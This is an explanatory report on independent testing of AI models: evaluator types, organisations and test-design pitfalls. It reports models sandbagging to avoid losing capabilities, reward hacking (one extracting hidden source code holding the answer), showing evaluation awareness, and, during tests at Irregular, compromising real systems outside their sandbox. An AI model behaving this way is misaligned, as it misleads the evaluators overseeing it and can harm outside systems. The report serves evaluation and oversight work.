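# Independent testing of AI systems: evaluators, their independence, and what a pilot test can show

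## Who tests AI systems for others, and what they offer

Independent testing of an AI system is testing by an organisation that neither built the system nor uses it. Companies that train AI models commission these tests before a release, and companies that buy AI products commission them before customers see the product. Auditors, insurers and governments use the results to decide how far to believe a company's account of its own system. Independent testing of the most capable models is only a few years old. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's support for outside tests of unreleased models to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. By October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*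 (2026).

### The basic terms

Suppose a bank wants a customer-service chatbot and pays for access to a model instead of training one. The company that built the model is the developer. The bank is the deployer, and its engineers add the instructions, the fee tables and a link to the account system. The client is whoever orders a test, which could be the developer, the bank or the bank's auditor.

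Product testing has long classified testers by their relation to the product. A first-party tester is the product's maker, as when a developer tests its own model or a bank's engineers test their own chatbot. A second-party tester is a customer, as when the bank tests the developer's model before signing the contract. A third-party tester is neither maker nor customer. The same team can fit two categories, since the bank's engineers are first-party testers of the chatbot and second-party testers of the model inside it.

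*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for having outsiders test AI systems. Developers cannot foresee every risk of a system they have built, partly because close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. They also have to judge whether a system is safe to release while competing to release it. The paper acknowledges, however, that testers with no stake in the result often cannot see enough of a system to judge it, whereas the company has a stake but knows the system from within. Much of the argument over AI evaluators is about how one organisation can have both knowledge of a system and independence from its developer.

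Testers offer several kinds of work, some of which deserve more weight than others. An evaluation is a single test or measurement, such as putting 400 questions about overdraft fees to a bank's chatbot and counting the wrong answers. A reader can conclude very little from that number alone. An assessment is a judgement on whether the evidence supports a claim. If the bank claims that the chatbot never shows one customer another customer's balance, an assessor would look at test results, read how the software checks a customer's identity, talk to the engineers, and then give an opinion on whether the claim is justified.

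An audit is an assessment against stated criteria that ends in a formal conclusion. For example, the bank might have a written rule that the chatbot must pass every report of fraud to a person immediately. The auditor compares the records with the rule and concludes that the bank followed it, or lists the cases where it did not. Assurance is a conclusion by an accountable third party, at a stated level of confidence, that a claim meets stated criteria. The bank's board or regulator hopes to get this from an audit. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a standard, so it requires a usable standard.

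That last condition is a problem for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, considers the science too new for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It treats an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses.

No one enforces standard meanings for these terms. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" to cover both measuring a system and checking a specific claim about it. OpenAI applies "third party assessment" to nearly everything outsiders do for it, from running tests to commenting on a draft paper. It is safer to ask what the tester did than to rely on what the work is called.

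### The organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the best known of the non-profits. According to its *Privacy Notice*, it is a 501(c)(3), the American category for tax-exempt charities, incorporated in Delaware. It studies what AI systems can do on their own over long stretches of work, and whether developers could lose control of them. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

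Transluce is also a 501(c)(3). It builds software for examining how AI agents behave and publishes evaluations and incident investigations. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows it to accept payment from a developer for an evaluation if it discloses that it was paid. As of that update, it had not done any paid evaluations.

Apollo Research used to belong in the same group, and older descriptions still put it there. It specialises in studying scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the charity that had housed it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It said it was doing so because a non-profit would struggle to meet demand for its work. The new company has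 investors and a separate product team, which began with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. Apollo now evaluates frontier developers' models and sells, or hopes to sell, safety products to companies that build or use advanced agents.

Irregular is a private company that tests models' hacking abilities. *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (Globes, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its users. In the summer of 2026 it became known that models being tested at Irregular had compromised real computer systems outside the test. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that in Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines open to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin,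 2026) added Google to the affected developers already known, which were Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Irregular, all four cases involved the same fault. When a few specialists test competing developers' models, one mistake in a test environment can affect several developers. Irregular was a third party when it tested the models, but it became a first party when it investigated the fault, because it was examining its own test environment.

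Other commercial firms test finished applications instead of models. They work for deployers like the bank and look for problems closer to ordinary product failures, such as wrong prices, leaked data, or promises the company never authorised.

Government institutes also test AI systems. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two have found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. Both concentrate on frontier models, so a bank would not normally expect either to test its chatbot.

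The newest entrants are large firms from established industries. In October 2026, Anthropic named Accenture, a publicly traded consultancy, as one of its evaluators, along with METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. An employee of UL Solutions, a publicly traded company that tests and certifies consumer and industrial products, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Accounting firms, which are mostly partnerships, have decades of practice in giving formal conclusions on other companies' claims. All of these firms know how to document a procedure and take responsibility for a signed conclusion. It is less clear whether they can tell when a model is gaming a test, and Anthropic's list of what an evaluator needs begins with expertise in how evaluations of frontier models go wrong.

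### Running tests on a model

A test result is useful only to someone who knows which claim it bears on. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI sorts the usual claims into three types: whether a model can plausibly produce some capability, how well a safeguard withstands an attack, and how models compare under equal conditions.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team brings its own methods. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of the model and a selection of its own results. Groups working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model with and without its safety restrictions, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. Several other groups could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's reason was that testers may find there signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test)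 that the final answers would not show.

The testers then took different approaches. METR measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. SecureBio contributed its Virology Capabilities Test. Other work covered scheming, laboratory experiment planning and offensive hacking. METR and Irregular published their own reports after OpenAI had reviewed them. OpenAI put summaries in the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.

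Most of this work supports claims about capability. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The effort to draw out a system's best performance or worst failure, known as elicitation, takes time. Tests can also be too easy to show a model's limits. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026, but had too few tasks that were hard enough to establish an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged the model probably unable to automate multi-week frontier research projects fully and reliably. It based this judgment only partly on its own tests, and also drew on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

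According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some evaluators get days to test a model when they would once have had weeks, and they often share a single connection to it with other testers and soon reach that connection's usage limits.

Expert probing relies on a specialist's judgement instead of the evaluator's test suite. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, harmful or not. Each expert worked through a whole biological scenario of their own devising and scored how useful the guidance would be to someone like themselves and to a novice. OpenAI received these scores, along with detailed comments on where the model had given real step-by-step help and where it had only summarised. It used them to check its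 claims about "novice uplift", the extent to which a model brings a motivated beginner closer to doing something dangerous. No beginners took part, so the novice scores are experts' estimates, and experts may forget what beginners find hard.

### Reviewing the method: gpt-oss

Sometimes an outside team reviews the developer's tests instead of running its own. The best-documented case is gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train the model further. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether a malicious person could train gpt-oss to reach the "High" level of danger in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on severe risks.

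OpenAI trained the model as an attacker might, using its own reinforcement-learning system throughout. It first trained a version to comply with unsafe requests. For the biology test, it then trained the model to browse the web and gave it material from human experts relevant to biological risk. For the cybersecurity test, it trained the model on hacking exercises. Afterwards, it measured how dangerous the resulting models were.

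OpenAI decided against asking outsiders to repeat all this. It argued that few organisations outside the big AI companies have the infrastructure or know-how for training on that scale, so a smaller group's attempt would probably have shown little about the worst case. This argument has some merit, because the failure of a weaker attack would not have shown that a stronger one would also fail.

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They received an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. They also had one hour to question the researchers. OpenAI set the scope of the review. According to METR (2025), a recommendation was in scope if it would improve elicitation or add evaluations, concerned catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days with data that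 OpenAI could obtain. METR did not judge the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can correct an error in a laboratory procedure. METR gave this test attention because OpenAI's earlier o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three of the four biology tests. If the next model passed ProtocolQA too, it would be hard to keep calling it safe, so the safety judgment depended heavily on whether the test worked.

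OpenAI changed the experiment in response to the review. It added biology procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, to train the attacker's version of the model in the skill in question. It built a new troubleshooting test with questions that could not have been in the model's training data, updated an outdated virology test, and tried a stronger harness (the prompts, tools and control logic through which a model carries out a task) in the cybersecurity evaluations. It also reported separately how often the model failed because it refused and how often it failed because it could not do the task. By OpenAI's count in the gpt-oss model card, it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent.

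OpenAI turned down some recommendations, including one to run every evaluation with a "best of N" set-up, in which the model makes many attempts and the best one counts. It expected this to add little. It also kept ProtocolQA in its thresholds, despite a recommendation to drop it, because it thought the test picked up something the others missed.

By METR's reading of the model card, OpenAI incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference is probably the recommendation that METR classed as only partly addressed, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it decides by a holistic process, and later that it has internal thresholds fixed in advance, but it did not show them to METR. The reviewers could therefore judge whether OpenAI was measuring well, but not how far the results were from the thresholds.

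The result was a better experiment and a public list of what had changed. This supports the claim that OpenAI's method was a reasonable way to estimate the worst case. Readers still have to take OpenAI's word that the runs went as it described and that gpt-oss stayed below "High".

### Testing what a deployer has built

Application testing is the service that matters most to the bank. The bank supplies a test copy of the chatbot with dummy accounts, the instructions and documents it uses, and the policies that define a wrong answer. The evaluator writes ordinary and hostile conversations, runs them and scores the replies. For example, a confused pensioner might ask the same question three times, or a fraudster might claim to be a customer's husband. The evaluator then gives the bank a list of failures with transcripts and, if the sample allows, an estimate of how often each kind occurs.

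That supports a claim about this chatbot, as configured that week, on the kinds of request the tester thought of. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. They don't think testing the model is enough, and want separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings. The bank cannot substitute the developer's system card for its own test, because whoever tested the model never saw the bank's fee table.

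A bias audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently. A well-known example is the audit that a 2021 New York City law requires for AI hiring tools. The employer gives the auditor records of each applicant's sex and ethnicity and whether the tool selected them. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

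The audit produces a table of such ratios, which can show differences in outcome but not what causes them or whether the tool picks good employees. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the law as a mandate whose scope appears too narrow to change much in what employers do. A chatbot is harder to audit this way because customers do not state their ethnicity when they ask about a card. The tester would have to write pairs of messages that differ only in a name or in the writer's command of English and compare the replies.

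### Looking at an incident, or at a whole company

In an incident investigation, the evaluator reconstructs what went wrong and why, using logs, transcripts and access to the people involved, which the client supplies. After AI agents at OpenAI were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises but went back twice because the data available on the first visit had limitations. An investigation like this can support claims about what caused an incident, but it gives almost no information about how often the same thing would happen elsewhere.

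The broadest service is the company-wide risk report, which assesses how much danger a developer's models and practices pose taken together. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, based on a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The subject was loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised on the pilot's structure, the negotiation of the agreements and the launch. Giving one outsider access to the files of four competitors takes a good deal of legal drafting, and the contents of such a report depend on the agreed terms as well as on the evaluators' skill.

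A few weeks after the Frontier Risk Report, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 with a minimal set of tasks, and it took much of its background on earlier models from that report. A broad assessment can make later, quicker tests more informative in this way.

The depth of company-level work varies widely, even between the same evaluator and company. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR from a single internal document and called the result relatively lightweight. Sixteen days later, METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had deep access for this assessment but could show less of what it saw, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators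 had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three functions

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the companies whose models the evaluators test. It classifies third-party assessments by what they do for the developer.

Confirmation means checking the developer's existing work. An outsider may re-run the developer's tests, review the method, as in the gpt-oss case, or check all the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Robustness means testing the same safety claim with the outsider's own methods or by attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. The outside tests of GPT-5 are an example. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who helps design a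 test for internal use. Expert probing comes closest to this.

The scheme is useful, and the Forum is candid about the weaknesses of each kind of work. It says that a methodology review will miss mistakes that show up only when someone runs the tests, and that re-running tests takes a lot of time and computing power and may be impossible if the method is secret. It also says that confidence should rise when several outsiders reach the same answer using different methods. This seems right, provided that they did not all start from the developer's description of the problem.

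But the developers being tested drew up the Forum's scheme. In all three functions, the outsider serves a process that the developer runs, and developers choose when to engage assessors and how deeply. Assessors would receive only the minimum information necessary, whereas Brundage and colleagues ask for deep access to non-public material. The scheme also does not cover regulatory compliance, broader auditing or general performance tests, so it excludes most of what the bank needs. It is poorly suited to incident investigations too, because they begin after the developer's process has failed.

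### What each client wants from a test

Developers want to hear about problems while there is still time to fix them, which is why OpenAI asked its gpt-oss reviewers for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. They also want results they can show to others. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to see four benefits: fewer costly incidents, trust among business and government customers, possible evidence in court, and an edge in competitive bids. Developers do not want rivals to learn how their models work.

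The bank wants to know whether to switch the chatbot on. It would gladly rely on somebody else's testing of the underlying model, because it has few people who could do that work. If a customer later loses money, the bank will want to show that it took reasonable care. An insurer in the same position would ask for numbers it can compare across companies.

Auditors have to sign a conclusion, so they want evidence they can trace. They need to know which version of the system the testers examined, which criteria they applied, who ran the test, what they left out, and where the records are. Without these details, even an important finding is of little use to an auditor.

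Clients need different tests, although sharing one report would be cheaper. Testers who work for a developer often remove the model's safeguards and look for the most harmful things it can do. A bank's customers will use only the ordinary version, through the bank's instructions, so the bank needs to know how that version performs in everyday use. The results of the developer's test, whether frightening or reassuring, may be irrelevant to the bank, since a model that cannot help to make a virus can still misquote an overdraft fee.

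Confidentiality also limits what others can learn from a developer's outside test. Brundage and colleagues propose full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Those versions would help the bank, which mostly needs the conclusion and its limits. They would help the bank's auditor less, because the passages a developer redacts may contain the evidence. An auditor who wants to rely on the test will usually have to ask for more than the published report, and the evaluator may need the developer's permission to provide it.

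## How a test is designed, and what can make its result wrong

A test result can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the AI system. For example, the evaluator may have stopped a model before it finished, or set it a task that nobody could solve. A careful evaluator therefore works in a fairly fixed order: state the claim being tested, specify the exact system, choose the tasks, harness and budget, draw out the system's performance, score it, check for distortions, and report.

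### Stating the claim

Evaluators should settle the claim first because the later choices depend on it. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published its first joint guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network asks evaluators to define precisely what they will measure and to acknowledge what the definition leaves out. For example, "good customer service" is too vague for the bank from the previous section to measure, but the bank could measure whether its chatbot states the right overdraft fee for a customer's account. That definition leaves out tone and speed. If a skill has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately, because a wrong fee may come from misreading the question or from looking in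 the wrong table.

As an even earlier step, the French institute in the network suggests that evaluators who are short of time ask which decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision. This advice is reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a test needs a different set-up depending on whether the claim is about what a model can do, how it compares with another model, or how well its safeguards hold. For a capability claim, the evaluator should give the model the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably have. For a comparison, the evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and uses either one harness for every model or a set of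 harnesses chosen in advance. For a claim about safeguards, testers attack as a particular kind of adversary would, with that adversary's resources. They miss serious weaknesses if they attack too weakly, and can exaggerate how likely or severe an attack is if their budget is unrealistically large.

One set-up can rarely support all three claims. A harness tailored to one model shows that model at its best but makes comparisons with other models unfair. Using the same harness for every model is fairer, though it may understate what each can do. The network allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do, but wants the scoring to stay the same in every case.

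### A comparison in detail: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, is designed for comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeeded. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

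P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

METR estimates a and b from the model's successes and failures. The probability of success is one half when a − b log t = 0, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). Horizons at higher reliability are shorter. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon is easy to misread. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also thinks its human completion times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than people who do similar work in their regular jobs.

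Ratios between horizons are even harder to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much one has improved on another.

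### Fixing the exact system

Evaluators can test different systems under the same model name. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can run the same checkpoint with different tools, safeguards and amounts of reasoning. According to the network, companies that host a model may also store its weights at lower precision or limit how much text it can take in, and either can change its abilities. The guide suggests running a few test items first and investigating if the results are far from the developer's published scores.

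A test result may not apply to the released system if the developer changes the system after the test. AISI tested the safeguards against misuse for hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and found a serious weakness. OpenAI updated the safeguards before the release, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault. AISI therefore could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and its result covers only the earlier ones. OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card. It also reported that the final configuration blocked every severe attack that other outside testers had found and verified.

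For the same reason, the bank's evaluator should record the model version, the instructions and the fee tables that it tested.

### Choosing tasks and eliciting performance

Tasks have to be hard enough to show differences between systems. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum, and it can then no longer rank the best models. The longest task in the AI Security Institute's suite of narrow hacking exercises would take a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks, so the institute could say little about the limits of either model's abilities. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research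 were also getting harder to measure.

Elicitation then proceeds by trial and error, with the evaluator repeatedly adjusting prompts and settings and checking the results. If the evaluator does this on the questions that will produce the final score, the set-up may come to fit those particular questions, making the score too high. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three groups: two to five questions to explore by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. With 400 questions, an evaluator might explore with four, tune on 296 and report results from the remaining 100. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions could tune on a much smaller share.

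METR similarly chooses a harness on a small development set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. This could take a day in theory, but it takes at least one to two weeks in practice because the equipment breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs.

The bank's evaluator should not tune the chatbot in this way, because the bank wants to know how its customers will experience the product, and the bank's instructions to the model are part of that product. The evaluator can still use separate questions to refine the scoring.

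### Harness and budget

The harness can determine whether an ability appears in a test at all. A model that can keep notes and retry a failed step may finish a long task that it would otherwise never complete. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long interaction as it grows. Someone testing the model without compaction would have underestimated its ability in these exercises.

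OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline for its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible when a test is meant to measure what OpenAI's customers could do. OpenAI also suggests using the open-source version of Codex as a common harness for comparing coding agents, but this may favour OpenAI's models.

The budget is how much computing the model may use before the evaluator stops it. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI varied this budget in its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the limit was holding the score down and the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

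AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why a fixed budget has this effect. Across 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so doubling a task's length multiplied the tokens needed by between about 1.6 and 2. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that would show the most about a strong model. One of AISI's ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

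When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about two hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, which made progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and Irregular, also concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

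More computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of health tasks, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Extra tokens seem most useful where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. The bank's evaluator probably doesn't need to use 100 million tokens on a conversation about fees, and the result would be weak evidence of how well a chatbot performs when it has to answer in seconds.

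OpenAI also wants evaluators to consider the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 20-hour range in one of ten attempts. If each attempt had cost $100, a success would have cost about $1,000, which a criminal gang might be willing to pay.

### Scoring the results

The same attempts can produce very different scores, depending on how they are counted. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks when each attempt counted separately, and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. The second figure is relevant to an attacker who can try again. Counting each attempt separately is more relevant when a user may try only once, such as a bank's customer asking a question.

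Many evaluators use an automated judge, a model or program that scores the outputs in place of a person. The network asks them to check its scores against people's judgments on a representative sample, since a judge's mistakes add to the error that comes from testing only some of the possible cases. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score. For example, it is easier for a program to check whether a chatbot stated the right fee than whether it calmed an angry customer.

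### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work that a test should measure. It can greatly change a result, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public list in April 2026. According to OpenAI, METR first calculated a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about six hours.

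Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates of the horizon, which depend on how one treats the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
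| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which is reasonable but can underestimate a model that would have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been informative. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It still judged the model unable to fully automate AI research, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

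How often a model cheats depends partly on the test. METR thinks the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the rate. Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts as well as scores. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, and people also look for them by hand. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs before changing any scores.

### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

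Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so OpenAI gave both AISI and the US government's CAISI a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer hacking requests, along with a version representative of the one it planned to release. A bank testing a chatbot should count needless refusals as failures, because its customers will get the ordinary version. OpenAI wants reports to state how many results were affected by refusals.

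A test is contaminated if its tasks or their answers were in the model's training data, or if the model could find them during the test. The score then partly reflects memory or a successful search. New or private tasks reduce the risk. Evaluators can also check whether the model reproduces details of a task before it has solved anything.

Broken tasks usually push a score down. The answer key may be wrong, a file may be missing, or the scoring may require a detail that isn't in the instructions. If the bank raised its overdraft fee last month and the evaluator still has the old fee list, a correct answer will count as an error. A faulty task can also push a score up, for instance if the solution is still in a folder that the model can open. A falling average doesn't show which of these has happened, so the network recommends reading transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs.

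### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to avoid the consequences of a high score. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research reported that GPT-5 did this in some tests in 2025 to avoid losing capabilities.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in situations where information available to the model indicated that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove an ability or block the model's release. It compared the results with those from a version of the test without that threat. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions, and 99.6% on a third even though it had an incentive to score below 50%.

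The transcripts made this result less reassuring. Under the threat in the third set, 52% of samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model thought someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends. In some samples, the model identified the exercise as a sandbagging test. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. The share of samples with such signs was 0% without the threat and 22.1% across all of Apollo's tests of the model. The difference the threat made suggests that its description revealed the test to the model. The model may have answered honestly because it is honest, or because it recognised the test.

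OpenAI published these numbers from Apollo's results in the system card. Apollo Research's own public list of assessments, *Scheming research*, gives only the overall conclusion that Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the earlier models it tested. A client who read only the list would miss the main reason for caution.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The model may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed them without mentioning it, so the drop is not necessarily good news. The network regards measuring unspoken awareness as an open research problem. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried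 if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

One partial remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary use. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, a new model answers real requests that users made to an earlier model. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Real requests seem less likely than invented scenarios to alert a model that it is being tested, but the method requires records of real use, which a bank launching its first chatbot will not have.

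### Containing the test

Tests of dangerous abilities are themselves dangerous because testers often switch off a model's safeguards and give it good tools and plenty of time. The test environment may then be the only thing that stops the model from doing harm outside the test.

In the incidents at Irregular, the barrier between the test and outside systems failed, and models under test compromised real computer systems. In Anthropic's case, the test machines had internet access even though Claude's instructions said it had none. A model told it is offline may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. The evaluator therefore has to check the machines' connection rather than rely on the instructions.

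The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a model can run programs without affecting anything outside. The network recommends careful sandboxing and no internet access unless the test needs it, partly because an online model can look up the answers. Some abilities are difficult to test offline, so the evaluator may have to build copies of websites and services. The bank's evaluator should likewise build a copy of the account system, because if a test conversation could trigger a real payment, the environment is not contained, however harmless the chatbot may seem.

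### What the report must disclose

OpenAI's May 2026 recommendations and the network's July guide overlap a good deal. The main difference is that OpenAI lists what a report should include, while the network often asks evaluators to keep a record without saying who should see it.

| Subject | OpenAI, May 2026 | The network, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, estimates a capability ceiling or tests safeguards | The objective, what the test measures and what it leaves out |
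| Tasks | Enough detail to show which skills or failures they test | Why each benchmark fits the objective, and how the evaluator divided the questions |
| System | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Model version, host, settings and whether safeguards were on |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, including cost per success where relevant | Reasoning effort and number of trials |
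| Elicitation | Harness choices, and how closely the test matches the broader claim | What the evaluator tried and discarded, and why |
| Validity | How the evaluator looked for distortions, and how confirmed cases changed the result | Statistical uncertainty, any awareness that the model expressed, and checks of automated judges against people |
| Records | Evidence that supports the result | Full logs of the model and the judge, with the version of the test code |

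OpenAI is more thorough than the network on budgets and on how cheating should affect a score. The network asks for error margins, which OpenAI's list of details omits, and for records that would let someone else repeat the work. An auditor will usually need both. OpenAI is also a developer whose models evaluators test, and it lets security and confidentiality limit what is disclosed.

The two sources differ in scope more than the table shows. The network wrote mainly for automated tests that use existing questions, and left out tests of safeguards and of agents that act over many steps. OpenAI's advice is mostly about the tests the network left out. Neither source settles how to test a model's propensities (how it tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do). Apollo's work on scheming is largely about propensities, as are many of the bank's questions about its chatbot.

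Full publication would also do some harm. The Canadian institute, whose advice AISI summarises, wants evaluators to be open about their purpose and methods but to withhold sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons or hacking. Publishing such tasks could help criminals, and later models might learn the answers in training. But if the tasks are withheld, outsiders cannot inspect them. A test of overdraft questions contains much less sensitive material, so the bank can ask its evaluator for all the questions, answers and scores, as long as nobody later uses the same questions to show that the chatbot has improved.

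## How a pilot runs for a company that uses AI

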